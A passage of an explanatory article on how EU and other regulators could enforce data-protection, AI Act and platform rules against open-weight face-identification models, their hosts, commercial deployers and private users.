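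A data protection authority can order a developer to delete photos it collected unlawfully, but an order against the model's weights has a clear legal basis only if the weights contain personal data. If they do, the GDPR also requires the developer to tell everyone who received the data about the erasure, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Meta collects contact details from people who download Llama 4 through Hugging Face, so it could write to many of them. Qwen3-VL's developer could not contact everyone this way, because anyone can download the model without giving a name.

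Meta can end the licence of a user who breaks its terms, and the user must then delete the model. Alibaba released Qwen3-VL under Apache 2.0, which is irrevocable, so the company cannot withdraw permission from people who already have the model and follow the licence's few conditions.

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a provider that refuses. It would first need to find a breach of the Act's rules for such models or a serious systemic risk, and naming celebrities is probably neither. Recalling open weights would also mean little more than asking people to delete their copies.

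Whether a foreign developer obeys will depend on what it has to lose in Europe. Alibaba runs cloud and shopping businesses there, so regulators have assets and revenue to target. A smaller laboratory that only posts weights online could ignore a fine as easily as Clearview has. The AI Act requires non-EU providers to appoint a representative in the EU but exempts those offering free and open-source models without systemic risk, so the authorities may again have nobody to contact.

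Hugging Face, which hosts model weights, is a US company with an office in Paris, so regulators can reach it much more easily than most of the people who upload models. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a hosting service can lose its protection from liability if it knows about illegal content and doesn't act quickly. National authorities can also order it to remove specific content. A regulator would first have to establish that publishing the weights was illegal, which depends on what they contain.

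The platform can find exact copies by comparing file fingerprints, short codes computed from a file's contents. But users often compress a model to run on a laptop, train it further or merge it with another one, and each of these changes the fingerprint. The platform could also search for the model's name, but somebody who wants to keep a banned model online will rename it. EU law also prohibits requiring platforms to monitor everything users upload. Even if Hugging Face removed every copy, people could still get the model from other sites, including ModelScope, Alibaba's own platform in China.

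Enforcement is most likely to work against the commercial deployer. A company that sells an app for naming strangers needs customers and a way to take payments, so it can't easily hide. An authority can treat it much as the FTC treated Rite Aid, by making it stop using the model, making it delete the photo gallery and its copy of the model, and checking later that it has complied. The authority doesn't have to find any other copy of the weights to do this. If it can show that the company broke the law in using the model, it may not matter whether the developer did.

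The exception is a company that puts itself beyond the authorities' reach. PimEyes, which Solomon says is believed to be registered in Belize, told the journalists that it does not process biometric data and only compares images. A service built on open weights could move offshore and make the same claim. The authorities could then pressure its customers, as the Dutch and Swedish regulators did with Clearview's, but that works poorly when the customers are thousands of individuals each paying a small fee.

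The AI Act's deployer duties do not apply to someone who runs a model at home for personal reasons, and in most cases neither does the GDPR. The police can act if that person stalks or threatens someone, and a court can order them to stay away from the victim or take down a post. A court could also confiscate the computer, but the person could download the same model again. Even if the victim learns that someone identified them, the only evidence may be on the user's computer, which the police have no reason to search until they suspect that person.
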